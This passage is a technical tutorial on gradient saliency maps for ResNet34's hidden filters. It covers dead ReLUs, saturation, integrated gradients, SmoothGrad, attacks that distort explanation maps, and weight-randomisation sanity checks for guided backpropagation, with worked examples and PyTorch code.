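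Datumbox's *The Batch Normalization layer of Keras is broken* reports that before Keras 2.1.3, a frozen batch normalization layer kept updating its statistics. Old Keras code can therefore have the same problem as PyTorch code without `model.eval()`.

The two libraries also define momentum in opposite ways. In Keras, it is the weight of the old value and defaults to 0.99, while in PyTorch it is the weight of the new value and defaults to 0.1. With these defaults, ten passes in training mode leave 90% of the original statistics in Keras and 35% in PyTorch. Copying 0.99 from Keras into PyTorch replaces almost all of the stored statistics in a single pass.

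### Checking a gradient map

For the layer2 filter, we can extend the code above to check that the gradient is exactly zero outside pixel rows and columns 23 to 201, as it must be in evaluation mode:

```python
outside = grad.clone()
outside[:, :, 23:202, 23:202] = 0
print(grad.abs().max(), outside.abs().max())
```

The first number should be positive and the second should be 0. Checking the first rules out an entirely blank map, which would also make the second 0. Some fast convolution routines may leave rounding errors just outside the square, but these should be many orders of magnitude smaller than the values inside. Faint nonzero values across the whole image suggest that the network is in training mode.

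The test can't detect whether the stored statistics drifted earlier, because the gradient stays inside the square either way once the network is back in evaluation mode. To rule out drift, we can load the weight file into a second copy of the network and compare all the parameters and buffers.

The test doesn't work for the layer4 filter either, because its theoretical field is larger than the image. The distortion is also worse in layer4, where one image has only 49 positions. For a unit with a normalised value of 3, the derivative with respect to its own input is 0.80 instead of 0.987, and the derivative with respect to a position with a normalised value of 2 is −0.14 instead of −0.009. We can still catch the error by putting two different photographs in one batch and differentiating a unit's activation on the first. In evaluation mode, the gradient with respect to every pixel of the second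 photograph must be exactly zero.

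## Filters whose gradient is zero or mostly noise

A gradient map can be blank or unreadable even when the code is correct and the network is in evaluation mode. The unit may be inactive, or its activation may have levelled off so that small changes to the image don't affect it. The gradient can also be large but so erratic that a change to the photograph too small to see gives a different map.

### Units that a ReLU has switched off

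A ReLU directly follows the normalised output of each filter in the first convolution of a residual block. If that output is −0.8 at some position, the activation after the ReLU is 0 and stays 0 under any sufficiently small change to the image. The gradient of that activation is therefore zero at all 150,528 pixel values. The same filter may be active on another photograph, or elsewhere in this one, so you can't tell from the zero gradient what it responds to.

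We can get a nonzero gradient by differentiating the value before the ReLU. For the earlier toy unit, a = max(0, 2p − q − 1), this value is −0.2 at p = 0.5 and q = 0.2, and its gradient is (2, −1), just as when the unit is on. This map shows which changes would bring the unit closer to switching on. Because the unit is off, the map can't show what it responds to in this photograph.

For a unit that is off and whose value before the ReLU is linear in the pixels, the smallest change to the image that brings it to the point of switching on has length |z|/‖w‖, where z is the value before the ReLU and w is its gradient. For the toy unit, this is 0.2/√5, or about 0.09. In deeper layers, the formula is only a rough guide, because other ReLUs switch along the way and change the gradient.

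Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues found in *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (2017) that ReLU units in networks with random weights were active for half their inputs on average. If that were also true of ResNet34, a randomly chosen photograph and position would give a blank map about half the time. Training may change the proportion. The top-image procedure avoids blank maps because it selects photographs on which the filter is active.

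Filters in a block's second convolution don't have this problem if we read their normalised output before the addition, because a negative value there still has a gradient.

### Saturation

A strongly active unit can also have almost no gradient. Suppose an activation depends on the contrast x of some pattern:

f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x)

As the pattern's contrast x increases from 0 to 1, the activation rises by 0.993 but saturates, so its slope, 5e^(−5x), falls from 5 to 0.034. The small gradient at full contrast makes the pattern seem unimportant, even though the activation would be zero without it.

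ResNet34's activations contain no exponentials, but ReLUs can also make a filter saturate. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x does and then stays flat. A filter could behave like this if it had a negative weight for an earlier filter that detects dark patches. Brightening a dark patch would raise the later filter's value until the earlier filter switched off, and brightening it further would have no effect.

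### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues' remedy is to collect gradients along a straight line from a baseline image x′ to the photograph x. For a unit with activation a, the integrated gradient of pixel value i is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂a(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

where α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the photograph. For the saturated function with a baseline of 0, the integral of 5e^(−5α) is 1 − e^(−5) = 0.993, the whole rise.

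With many pixels, the values add up to a(x) − a(x′), a property called completeness. The proof requires only that the function be continuous and differentiable almost everywhere, so it applies to a hidden unit as well as a class score.

For the toy unit at p = 0.9 and q = 0.2, with a baseline of (0, 0), the value before the ReLU is 1.6α − 1. The unit is on only for the last 37.5% of the line, so the integrated gradients are 0.9 × 2 × 0.375 = 0.675 for p and 0.2 × (−1) × 0.375 = −0.075 for q. They add up to the activation, 0.6, whereas multiplying the gradient by the input gave a total of 1.6.

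A suitable baseline can also show why a unit is off. At p = 0.5 and q = 0.2, a baseline of (0, 0) gives only zero attributions because the unit is off along the whole line. With a baseline of (1, 0), where the activation is 1, the attributions are −0.83 for p and −0.17 for q. Most of the drop from 1 to 0 is therefore due to p being darker than in the baseline.

In practice, a sum over a number of steps replaces the integral. Sundararajan and colleagues take the gradient at the end of each step and report that 20 to 300 steps usually come within 5% of the correct total. For our saturated function, taking the gradient at the middle of each step works much better:

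| Steps | Gradient at the end of each step | Gradient at the middle |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.766 | 0.983 |
| 20 | 0.874 | 0.991 |
| 50 | 0.944 | 0.993 |
| 300 | 0.985 | 0.993 |

Completeness provides a check. If the pixel values don't add up to a(x) − a(x′), we need more steps.

Completeness doesn't settle how to divide the total among the pixels. For the function min(x₁, x₂) with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), integrated gradients credit x₁ with the entire change, while another complete method, from economics, credits each input with half. Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result. They also argued that integrated gradients are the only method of their kind to treat interchangeable inputs equally. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that others have found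 counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and proves uniqueness under different sets of conditions.

### Choosing the baseline image

Integrated gradients explain the difference between two images, so the result depends on the baseline. Suppose a unit detects a dark line by subtracting the centre pixel from the average of its left and right neighbours. On a photograph with black in the centre and white on both sides, its activation is 1. All three baselines below are uniform, so the unit's activation on them is 0, but they give different maps:

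| Baseline | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| black | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| mid-grey | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| white | 0 | 1 | 0 |

With a black baseline, the dark line gets no credit because its pixels are the same in the input and the baseline. So black is a poor baseline if we suspect that a filter responds to something dark.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with a score near zero and no recognisable content, such as a black image or noise. The baseline needs both properties because a tiny adversarial change could make a photograph of another object score zero, and traces of that object could then appear in the map. Batch normalisation adds shifts, so even a black image may not give a hidden filter an activation near zero. We should therefore record the baseline activation a(x′) along with the map.

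A black image isn't quite featureless in ResNet34 either, because conv1's zero padding surrounds it with a brownish frame. After preprocessing, zero corresponds to the brownish average colour, while black is about −2.12 in red, −2.04 in green and −1.80 in blue. Using an image of the average colour as the baseline removes this edge at conv1, but pixels of that colour in the photograph then get zero attribution.

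*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) also lists a blurred copy of the photograph and a set of training images as possible baselines. Averaging the results over many training images makes the map less dependent on any one of them, but the map still shows a comparison with those images. Anyone reading it needs to know which baseline we used.

### Why multiplying by the image copies its structure

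Gradient × input is a one-step version of integrated gradients with a baseline of zero. It doesn't fix saturation. For our function at x = 1, it gives 1 × 0.034 = 0.034.

Multiplying the gradient by the image can also make a map look more informative than it is. Suppose the gradient is 0.2 at every pixel, and the preprocessed image is −1 on the left and 2 on the right. The product is −0.2 on the left and 0.4 on the right, so the map contains a sharp edge that isn't in the gradient. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) warn in *SmoothGrad* that this is why such maps look sharper, and that it's unclear how much of the sharpness comes from the photograph.

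Integrated gradients also have this problem, because their formula multiplies by x − x′. Sundararajan and colleagues then scaled the photograph's brightness by the result, so the photograph's structure entered their pictures twice. We can see what the network contributes by displaying the average gradient along the line from x′ to x without multiplying it by anything.

### The constant-shift test

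Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, tested whether maps depend on how the pixels are encoded. They trained a small fully connected network on handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. They then made a second network for values from −1 to 0, with the same weights but with first-layer constants adjusted to cancel the shift:

new constant = old constant − wᵀm

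Here w is a unit's weights and m is the shift added to the image. Both networks have the same output and input gradient for every digit, but gradient × input gave different maps for the two.

We can do the same with the toy unit by subtracting 1 from both inputs, which turns p = 0.9 and q = 0.2 into −0.1 and −0.8. The adjusted unit is max(0, 2p − q). Its activation is still 0.6 and its gradient is still (2, −1), but the products of gradient and input change from 1.8 and −0.2 to −0.2 and 0.8. As a result, q, which appeared to lower the activation, now appears to produce all of it.

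Integrated gradients passed the test with a black baseline, defined as the lowest pixel value in each encoding, but failed with a baseline of zero in both encodings. The black baseline also failed when Kindermans and colleagues shifted the images by a checkerboard pattern instead of a constant. When they used a hand-drawn cat as the shift, a cat appeared in the explanation of a digit.

One reply is that these failures come from not shifting the baseline with the images. If we add the same pattern to both, x − x′ doesn't change and neither do the integrated gradients. Kindermans and colleagues accept that normalising the data to undo a particular shift would solve many of the failures, but object that this only works for known shifts. *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues, 2019) points out that the test requires changing the network's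 constants, so it isn't an attack on a fixed network.

The test matters for ResNet34 because people can multiply the gradient by either the raw or the preprocessed pixels. A black pixel's red value contributes 0 with raw pixels and −2.12 times its derivative with preprocessed pixels. Switching between the two changes only the scale of the plain gradient.

### How an invisible change can alter the gradient

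Suppose an activation includes the term 3 × max(0, p − 0.5). When p rises from 0.499 to 0.501, the term adds only 0.003 to the activation, but its slope jumps from 0 to 3. ResNet34's ReLUs receive about 3.6 million values for each image, so even a tiny change to the image is likely to push some of them across zero.

*Pathwise Explanation of ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the higher-order terms of the Taylor expansion are zero between ReLU switches. The derivatives therefore can't show that a ReLU is about to switch.

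Smilkov and colleagues demonstrated the effect with Inception v3, another ImageNet classifier. They added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to a photograph, too little for a person to notice, and moved gradually from the original to the noisy version. At each step, they computed the derivatives of the class score with respect to one pixel's red, green and blue values. The derivatives changed sharply, even relative to the largest derivative in the image, although the network classified every version correctly.

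Training may leave much of the gradient unconstrained. Photographs are a tiny part of all possible images, and *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) shows mathematically that two functions can agree on such a part but have different derivatives in directions that lead out of it. A gradient map includes those directions, which would explain why a network can classify photographs reliably and still have gradients that look random.

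A map can also look blank because a few pixels have extremely large derivatives and set the brightness scale. Smilkov and colleagues capped the values at the 99th percentile before displaying them.

### SmoothGrad

Since the derivatives fluctuate so quickly, Smilkov and colleagues average them over noisy copies of the photograph. For a filter's activation a, the formula is

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) Σ ∂a(x + εₖ)/∂x

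where n is the number of copies and each εₖ is random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ.

They chose the number of copies, n, and the noise level, σ, by looking at the maps. Noise of 10% to 20% of the range between the image's darkest and brightest values gave the best balance between sharpness and the structure of the original image, although the best level varied between images. They saw little further change above 50 copies. If the fluctuations in different copies are independent, averaging 50 copies reduces them by a factor of about 7, and halving what remains takes 200 copies. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still uses about 50 copies, with 5% to 20% noise.

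The standard deviation of the noise depends on whether it is measured before or after ResNet34's preprocessing. Noise of 10% on raw pixels between 0 and 1 has a standard deviation of 0.1, which becomes about 0.44 after preprocessing.

SmoothGrad can restore a gradient to a unit just below its threshold. At p = 0.5 and q = 0.2, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 switches the toy unit on in about 19% of the copies, so the average gradient is about (0.37, −0.19) instead of (0, 0). This average describes the unit's behaviour on noisy images. If the noise greatly lowers a filter's activation, for example by hiding the fine texture the filter detects, the smooth map no longer describes the filter's response to the original photograph. We can check for this drop by recording the activation on every copy.

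A smoother map isn't necessarily more accurate. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues argue in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) that some methods produce smooth explanations by effectively replacing the network with a simpler one, and they measure the resulting gap. Smilkov and colleagues call their account of the noise a conjecture, and they had no ground truth to compare the maps with.

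SmoothGrad also doesn't correct flaws in the method it averages. Kindermans and colleagues found that SmoothGrad passed the constant-shift test when it averaged plain gradients but failed when it averaged gradient × input.

### What shortcuts do to the noise

In a deep network, the gradients for two different images may be almost uncorrelated. Balduzzi and colleagues call this shattering and calculated how quickly the correlation falls with depth in fully connected networks with random weights. They assume that each image switches on half the units in every layer, and that a quarter are on for both images. Half of the units that pass one image's gradient therefore also pass the other's, so the correlation halves at each layer and is 1/2ᴸ after L layers.

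A shortcut passes gradient for both images. If it carries as much gradient as the layer beside it, each block doubles the variance of the gradients but multiplies their covariance by only 1 + ½, so the correlation between the two images' gradients is multiplied by ¾ per block. Batch normalisation slows the decay further, so that the correlation falls as roughly 1/√L over L blocks, because later blocks change the signal by a smaller proportion.

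Applied to the depths of ResNet34, the formulas give:

| End of | Convolutions | Blocks | No shortcuts | Shortcuts only | Shortcuts and batch normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| layer1 | 7 | 3 | 0.008 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| layer2 | 15 | 7 | 0.00003 | 0.13 | 0.38 |
| layer4 | 33 | 16 | 0.0000000001 | 0.01 | 0.25 |

By this estimate, the gradients in a 34-layer residual network should be much less erratic than those in a plain network of the same depth, but still far from smooth. The numbers don't apply directly to the pretrained network, partly because it has a ReLU after each addition, which the calculation leaves out. Balduzzi and colleagues also expect shattering to decrease during training.

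Their experiments support the comparison between the two kinds of network. They took networks with random weights and a single number as input, and computed the gradient at 256 input values between −2 and 2. In a 24-layer network without shortcuts, the gradients looked like white noise, with no visible relation between neighbouring points. The gradients of a 50-layer network with shortcuts had much more structure. Convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 photographs showed a similar difference. However, in both experiments the networks with shortcuts multiplied each block's contribution by 0.1 before adding it to the shortcut, which ResNet34 doesn't do.

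### Attacks on gradient maps

In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) looked for small changes to an image that alter its saliency map as much as possible without altering the predicted class. They used 512 ImageNet photographs and SqueezeNet, a small pretrained classifier. They let each pixel value change by at most 8, presumably on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

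Even random changes of +8 or −8 had a large effect. On average, less than 30% of the 1,000 most sensitive pixels stayed in the top 1,000, whether the maps came from plain gradients, integrated gradients or DeepLift. Some agreement remained, since two unrelated maps of a 224×224 image would share about 2% of their top 1,000 pixels. The overall shape of the maps also stayed largely intact.

Deliberate changes to the image distorted the saliency map more than random ones did. The attack computes how the map depends on the image and repeatedly adjusts the pixels in the direction that changes the map most. Because the map is already built from gradients, this requires a second derivative, which is zero almost everywhere in a ReLU network. The attack therefore used a smooth curve in place of each ReLU while adjusting the image, and the finished image was then tested on the original network. In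 one case, the map's focus moved from a trailer truck to a cloud above it. Integrated gradients were the hardest to attack, but they could still be changed this way.

Dombrowski and colleagues went further and made the map match a target of their choice. They minimised

‖h(x*) − hₜ‖² + γ‖g(x*) − g(x)‖²

where x* is the altered image, h is its map, hₜ is the target map and g is the network's output. The factor γ sets how strongly they penalise a change in the output. In one example, they gave a photograph of a dog the map of a cat. They ran the attack on 100 photographs per method with the network VGG16, and the output typically changed by only about 0.001. They report comparable results for ResNet18.

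They trace the problem to curvature. Images with the same output form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. Where the surface bends sharply, a short step along it turns the gradient without changing the output. ReLUs create sharp bends, so Dombrowski and colleagues replaced them with the smooth function

softplus(x) = (1/β) log(1 + e^(βx))

while computing the map. A lower β makes the bends gentler, and a value of around 1 worked well. This largely restored the original maps and required only one backward pass, whereas SmoothGrad needs one for every noisy copy. An attacker who knew about the smoothing could target the smoothed maps too, but with less success.

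Other attacks alter the network rather than the photograph. *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) modified a layer of ResNet50 so that gradient ascent produced nearly identical images for all 512 of its units. Checking the weight file rules out this kind of manipulation.

Ghorbani and colleagues don't conclude that gradient maps are wrong. Each map correctly shows the network's sensitivity at its own image, and the maps differ because the network behaves differently at the two images. For someone analysing ordinary photographs, the random changes are the greater concern, since image compression or resizing could have a similar effect without an attacker.

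### From class scores to hidden filters

The results on saturation, completeness and the constant-shift test apply directly to filters because their arithmetic holds for any activation. The noise measurements and the attacks used class scores, and how far those results apply to a filter depends on its depth.

The gradient map for a conv1 unit before its ReLU is always the kernel, so neither noise nor an attack can change it. After the ReLU, they can only switch the map between the kernel and zero, and whenever the map is zero, the activation is too. An attacker could use the same procedure on our layer2 filter, with the filter's activation in place of the class score. This filter's maps may be more stable than those for a class score, because the gradient passes through fewer ReLUs and only pixels inside the 179-pixel square affect the activation. The layer4 filter is almost as deep as the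 class score and should have similar problems.

*Backward Feature Correction* (2020) gives some direct evidence of noise in hidden units. It used gradient ascent on neurons in a small version of ResNet34 for 32×32 images. The resulting images looked like high-frequency noise after ordinary training, but showed recognisable patterns after adversarial training, in which the network learns from images altered to mislead it. Kobayashi and Shouno obtained recognisable patterns from an ordinary full-sized ResNet34, so the noise isn't inevitable.

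Adversarial training also makes gradient maps for class scores sparser. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation for two-layer networks, based on a related form of training that favours gradients concentrated on few inputs. We can't use adversarial training on a frozen network, because retraining would change the filters we want to explain.

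We can measure the stability of our filter's map by adding faint noise to the photograph, computing the gradient again and comparing the 1,000 most sensitive pixels in each map. For the layer2 filter, two unrelated maps spread evenly over the 179-pixel square would share about 3% of these pixels. Unrelated maps will probably overlap more, because sensitivity is usually highest near the centre, so a better baseline is the overlap between maps of the same unit for different photographs.

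## Maps that stay the same when the weights are scrambled

Plain gradient maps are often noisy, so many people use guided backpropagation, which gives much cleaner maps. However, these cleaner maps may hardly change when you replace the network's trained weights with random numbers. A map that looks the same with and without training can't show what a filter has learned.

### Three rules for going back through a ReLU

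Zeiler and Fergus called their method of projecting activations back to pixels a deconvolutional network. It sets every activation in a layer to zero except the chosen one, then works back towards the image by returning values to the positions where max-pooling found its maxima, replacing negative values with zero, and applying each layer's filters in flipped form.

Simonyan and colleagues showed that the deconvolutional network differs from ordinary backpropagation only at the ReLU. Backpropagation passes a value back only where the ReLU's input was positive in the forward pass, while the deconvolutional network passes it back only where the value itself is positive. *Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) introduced guided backpropagation, which requires both to be positive.

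Suppose four ReLUs have the forward inputs 2, −1, 3 and −4, and later layers send back the gradients 0.5, 0.7, −0.2 and −0.6:

| Rule | Passes a value if | Result |
|---|---|---|
| plain gradient | the forward input is positive | 0.5, 0, −0.2, 0 |
| deconvolutional network | the incoming gradient is positive | 0.5, 0.7, 0, 0 |
| guided backpropagation | both are positive | 0.5, 0, 0, 0 |

Only the first rule gives the derivative. The deconvolutional network passes 0.7 through a ReLU that is off, although a small change to that ReLU's input would not affect the activation. Guided backpropagation drops the −0.2, although raising that ReLU's input would lower the activation.

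The review *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* (2021) explains that guided backpropagation drops negative gradients because they lower the activation we want to visualise. The review's example guided backpropagation maps for a ResNet34 mark fewer pixels as important and look slightly sharper. But the patterns that lower a filter's activation can be part of what defines it, as when a filter responds to stripes but not to grids and the negative gradients distinguish the two.

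Guided backpropagation can also leave a residual block's convolutions out of the gradient entirely. In the earlier one-channel block, the derivative was 0.7, the sum of 1 from the skip connection and −0.3 from the convolutions. Guided backpropagation drops the −0.3 at the inner ReLU and returns 1, as if the block had no convolutions.

### Replacing the trained weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Julius Adebayo and colleagues compared maps of the same image before and after randomising a network's weights. Their main network was a pretrained Inception v3. They randomised it cumulatively in 17 steps, one block at a time from the class scores back towards the image, including each block's batch normalisation values. In a second version, they randomised a single layer and left the others trained. They also tested small convolutional and fully connected networks trained on handwritten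 digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothing (Fashion MNIST).

They used four measures of similarity between maps:

- Spearman rank correlation, which compares the order of the pixels from the lowest value to the highest
- the same correlation after taking absolute values
- the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares brightness, contrast and structure in small windows
- the correlation between histograms of edge directions in each part of the map

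Unrelated random maps scored close to zero on all four.

Plain gradients changed when the weights were scrambled, but guided backpropagation maps barely changed in either version of the test. In another example, using a network trained to estimate children's bone age from X-rays, the guided maps were virtually indistinguishable from those of a completely random network.

In another test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Its accuracy on new images was no better than chance. They compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. The plain gradient maps again differed considerably. The guided maps also differed visibly, but they still highlighted most of the digit, so someone could mistake them for a sensible explanation. The test used only MNIST and Fashion MNIST, so the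 effect on photographs could be larger or smaller.

### How absolute values hid the changes

For integrated gradients and gradient × input, the result depended on the measure of similarity. In the maps of a photograph of a bird, the bird was still recognisable after several blocks of Inception v3 had random weights. The rank correlation of absolute values, SSIM and the edge histograms also showed considerable similarity to the original maps. But the signed rank correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

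Both methods multiply by the image, which hides changes in the gradient. Here is an example with four pixels:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| image | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| trained network's gradient | 0.3 | −0.5 | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| random network's gradient | −0.2 | 0.7 | −0.5 | 0.7 |
| trained network's product | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | −0.32 |
| random network's product | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.56 |

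Both products highlight pixels 3 and 4, because the image is zero elsewhere. Their rank correlation is 0.78 when we take absolute values and −1 when we keep the signs. A person looking at the maps is likely to notice which pixels stand out but miss that the signs have reversed.

Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, computed integrated gradients for an Inception network with and without multiplying by the difference from the baseline, and repeated the randomisation ten times per layer. Without the multiplication, SSIM was only about half as high, and the maps looked random from the third randomised layer on. The rank correlation was close to zero for both versions from the first randomised layer on. Integrated gradients can therefore seem to pass or fail the test depending on the measure.

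They also found that how the weights are randomised matters. Their new weights probably made the network less smooth, which made its gradients noisier. Some of the change in a map may therefore come from this noise rather than from the loss of what the network had learned.

Guided backpropagation doesn't multiply by the image, so it must fail for a different reason.

### Why guided backpropagation redraws the image

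The gradient map of any filter after conv1 is a sum of overlapping copies of conv1's kernels. With guided backpropagation, a kernel is included only where its filter is active, and its weight in the sum is always positive. (The kernel here includes the batch normalisation factor, which can reverse its sign.) A filter is usually active because its kernel resembles the image patch beneath it, so adding up many such kernels tends to reproduce the patch.

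Suppose a patch has two pixels with values (1, 0), and eight filters point in evenly spaced directions around the circle, starting with (1, 0), (0.7, 0.7) and (0, 1). Three of them respond positively to the patch: (1, 0), (0.7, 0.7) and (0.7, −0.7). These three add up to (2.4, 0), a multiple of the patch.

Suppose the gradients arriving at these three filters are 1, −1 and 1. The plain gradient is (1, −1.4), which is very different from the patch. Guided backpropagation drops the second filter and gives (1.7, −0.7), which is closer. With many more filters, the errors would mostly cancel.

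Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, proved this for a network with one convolution, a ReLU and a fully connected layer, all with random Gaussian weights. For a patch y and weights with standard deviation c, the average kernel, counting inactive filters as zero, is

(c/√(2π)) × y/‖y‖

The parts of the kernels perpendicular to y cancel on average, but their parts along y can't, because a filter is active only if that part is positive. Multiplying the kernels by positive weights keeps their average pointing along y. Putting the patches together gives approximately the original image, whichever class score we start from.

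In the plain gradient, the weights from the next layer are as often negative as positive, so the average is zero and only noise remains. The deconvolutional network also gives noise in this small network, because it includes the kernels of inactive filters. Adding max-pooling after the ReLU excludes most of those kernels, because the maximum usually belongs to an active unit, so the result is no longer only noise. ResNet34 has max-pooling in this place, so the theory predicts that a deconvolutional network would also partly redraw the image there.

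Small filters make this easier, since it takes fewer of them to cover all directions. In the experiments, a random convolutional network with 64 filters, the same number as in ResNet34's conv1, gave a clearer picture than a fully connected one with 70,000 hidden units.

Training reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. Trained first-layer filters mostly detect edges, so patches without edges activate few of them and disappear from the map. Later layers remove more patches. Nie and colleagues call the result partial image recovery.

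They tested this on VGG-16 by loading trained weights up to a certain layer and leaving the later layers random. Each additional trained convolutional layer removed more of the background from the guided map, but training the fully connected layers made almost no difference. When they randomised only the first convolution, the map became blurry. Guided maps therefore depend on the weights, especially those of early layers, even though Adebayo and colleagues measured little change.

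For each of 10,000 ImageNet images, Nie and colleagues computed maps for two random classes. On average, the distance between the two maps was much larger for plain gradients than for guided backpropagation or the deconvolutional network, both in a trained VGG-16 and in one with random weights.

ResNet-50 gave similar results, but with additional grid-like textures. Nie and colleagues suspect that the shortcut connections cause these textures. The stride-2 convolutions could also be responsible, since they cause checkerboard patterns in plain gradients.

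Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, give another reason why the starting point matters so little. Some modified backward passes amount to multiplying by a long chain of matrices without negative entries, and such a chain converges to a matrix of rank 1. A rank-1 matrix turns every starting vector into a multiple of the same vector. For example, repeated multiplication by the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) gives:

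| Steps | Starting from (1, 0) | Starting from (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | (1, 2) |
| 2 | (5, 4) | (4, 5) |
| 3 | (14, 13) | (13, 14) |

After three steps, the two results are almost the same. Guided backpropagation doesn't fit this description exactly, because its convolutions keep their negative weights, but Sixt and colleagues measured the same convergence in it on VGG-16 and ResNet-50. Of the modified methods they tested, only DeepLift did not show it.

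These explanations are still incomplete. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) argues that existing theories mostly explain one behaviour at a time, and tries to give a single explanation for why such maps look meaningful and why they change little when the weights are randomised.

### When the map hardly depends on the chosen unit

Most of these tests used class scores. *Salient deconvolutional networks* (Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2016) gives more direct evidence for filters. Mahendran and Vedaldi ran an image through AlexNet, kept the settings of its ReLUs and max-pooling fixed, and computed maps from three starting points in the same layer: the most active unit, another unit chosen at random, and a random positive mixture of all units.

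The maps barely differed, particularly in deeper layers. This was true of guided backpropagation, the deconvolutional network and even plain gradients. Mahendran and Vedaldi concluded that such maps mainly reflect which ReLUs are on and where the maxima are, which is information from the image rather than from the chosen unit.

To measure this information, they trained another network to reconstruct images from AlexNet's output. When that network was given both the ReLU settings and the positions of the maxima, its error was 15% lower than with the positions alone and 46% lower than with the ReLU settings alone. ResNet34 has about 18 times as many ReLU values as pooled ones, so the relative importance of the two may be different there.

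Mahendran and Vedaldi's result for plain gradients seems to contradict the large distances that Nie and colleagues measured between classes. This may be because Mahendran and Vedaldi judged the maps by eye, and two noisy maps can cover the same object and look alike even if most of their individual values differ. The two experiments also used different networks, and neither included ResNet34's hidden filters.

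ResNet34's architecture shows why neighbouring filters might have similar maps. Two filters at the same position in the last convolution of layer2 read the same 1,152 values from the layer below, and each value has its own input gradient. Each filter's plain gradient map is the sum of these 1,152 gradients, weighted by that filter's weights. If the gradients all highlight the same object, most weighted sums will too.

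This also affects how we read a filter's top images. Chu and colleagues used guided backpropagation on the top photographs for a ResNet50 channel, and the maps showed tandem bicycles. The channel determined which photographs appeared, but the bicycle's outline in each map is much weaker evidence of what the channel responds to, because a different channel might have produced a similar outline from the same photograph.

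Mahendran and Vedaldi point out that gradient ascent from random noise largely avoids the problem. No photograph determines the ReLU settings, and they change as the image changes.

### Tasks on which guided backpropagation passes

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that similar maps don't always mean the method ignores the network. An MNIST image contains only a digit on a black background, so a trained network should respond to the digit, and a random network probably will too. The maps may therefore be similar even if the method describes both networks correctly. Yona and Greenfeld suspect the same problem with ImageNet, where the labelled object is often alone and near the centre.

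They therefore designed tasks where the right answer depends on only part of the image. In one, they placed two small ImageNet photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon. One photograph came from five classes that determined the label, and the other came from five classes that had no effect on it. They fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet18 on these pairs until it reached about 77% accuracy.

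With both plain gradients and guided backpropagation, the map from this network highlighted only the espresso. Maps from a ResNet18 with random weights, and from the pretrained ResNet18 before the extra training, highlighted both photographs. Guided backpropagation also passed similar tests with digits, including one where the task was to tell whether half of the digit was missing.

These results rule out the strongest claim against guided backpropagation, that its maps don't depend on the weights at all. They fit with partial image recovery, since training can remove one of the two photographs from the map. But locating the right photograph is a fairly easy test, and passing it doesn't show that the lines drawn inside the espresso cup are the ones the network uses. The evidence also consists mainly of example maps, without the similarity scores that Adebayo and colleagues reported.

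Yona and Greenfeld think the randomisation test may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones, and suggest comparing methods on specific tasks with known answers. They don't claim that passing the test makes a method reliable.

### Two checks for one filter

We can adapt these tests to filter 17 in the last convolution of layer2. The first check compares its map with that of another filter at the same position on the same photograph. The second compares it with the map from a randomly initialised ResNet34. This code continues from the earlier example, with the same `model`, `image`, `saved` and `keep`:

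```python
def gradient_map(net, k):
    handle = net.layer2[3].bn2.register_forward_hook(keep)
    net(image)
    handle.remove()
    activation = saved["map"][0, k, 14, 14]
    grad, = torch.autograd.grad(activation, image)
    return grad[0, :, 23:202, 23:202].flatten()

def rank_correlation(a, b):
    ranks = [v.argsort().argsort().double() for v in (a, b)]
    return torch.corrcoef(torch.stack(ranks))[0, 1].item()

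untrained = resnet34(weights=None).eval().requires_grad_(False)

original = gradient_map(model, 17)
other_filter = gradient_map(model, 18)
random_network = gradient_map(untrained, 17)

print(rank_correlation(original, other_filter))
print(rank_correlation(original, random_network))
```

The code keeps the signs and uses only pixels inside the unit's 179-pixel square. If we instead took one absolute value per pixel and included the entire image, the rank correlation would be about 0.73 even if the maps were unrelated inside the square, because every pixel outside it would be zero in both maps. Even inside the square, absolute values can correlate because all the maps, including those from an untrained network, tend to be strongest near the centre.

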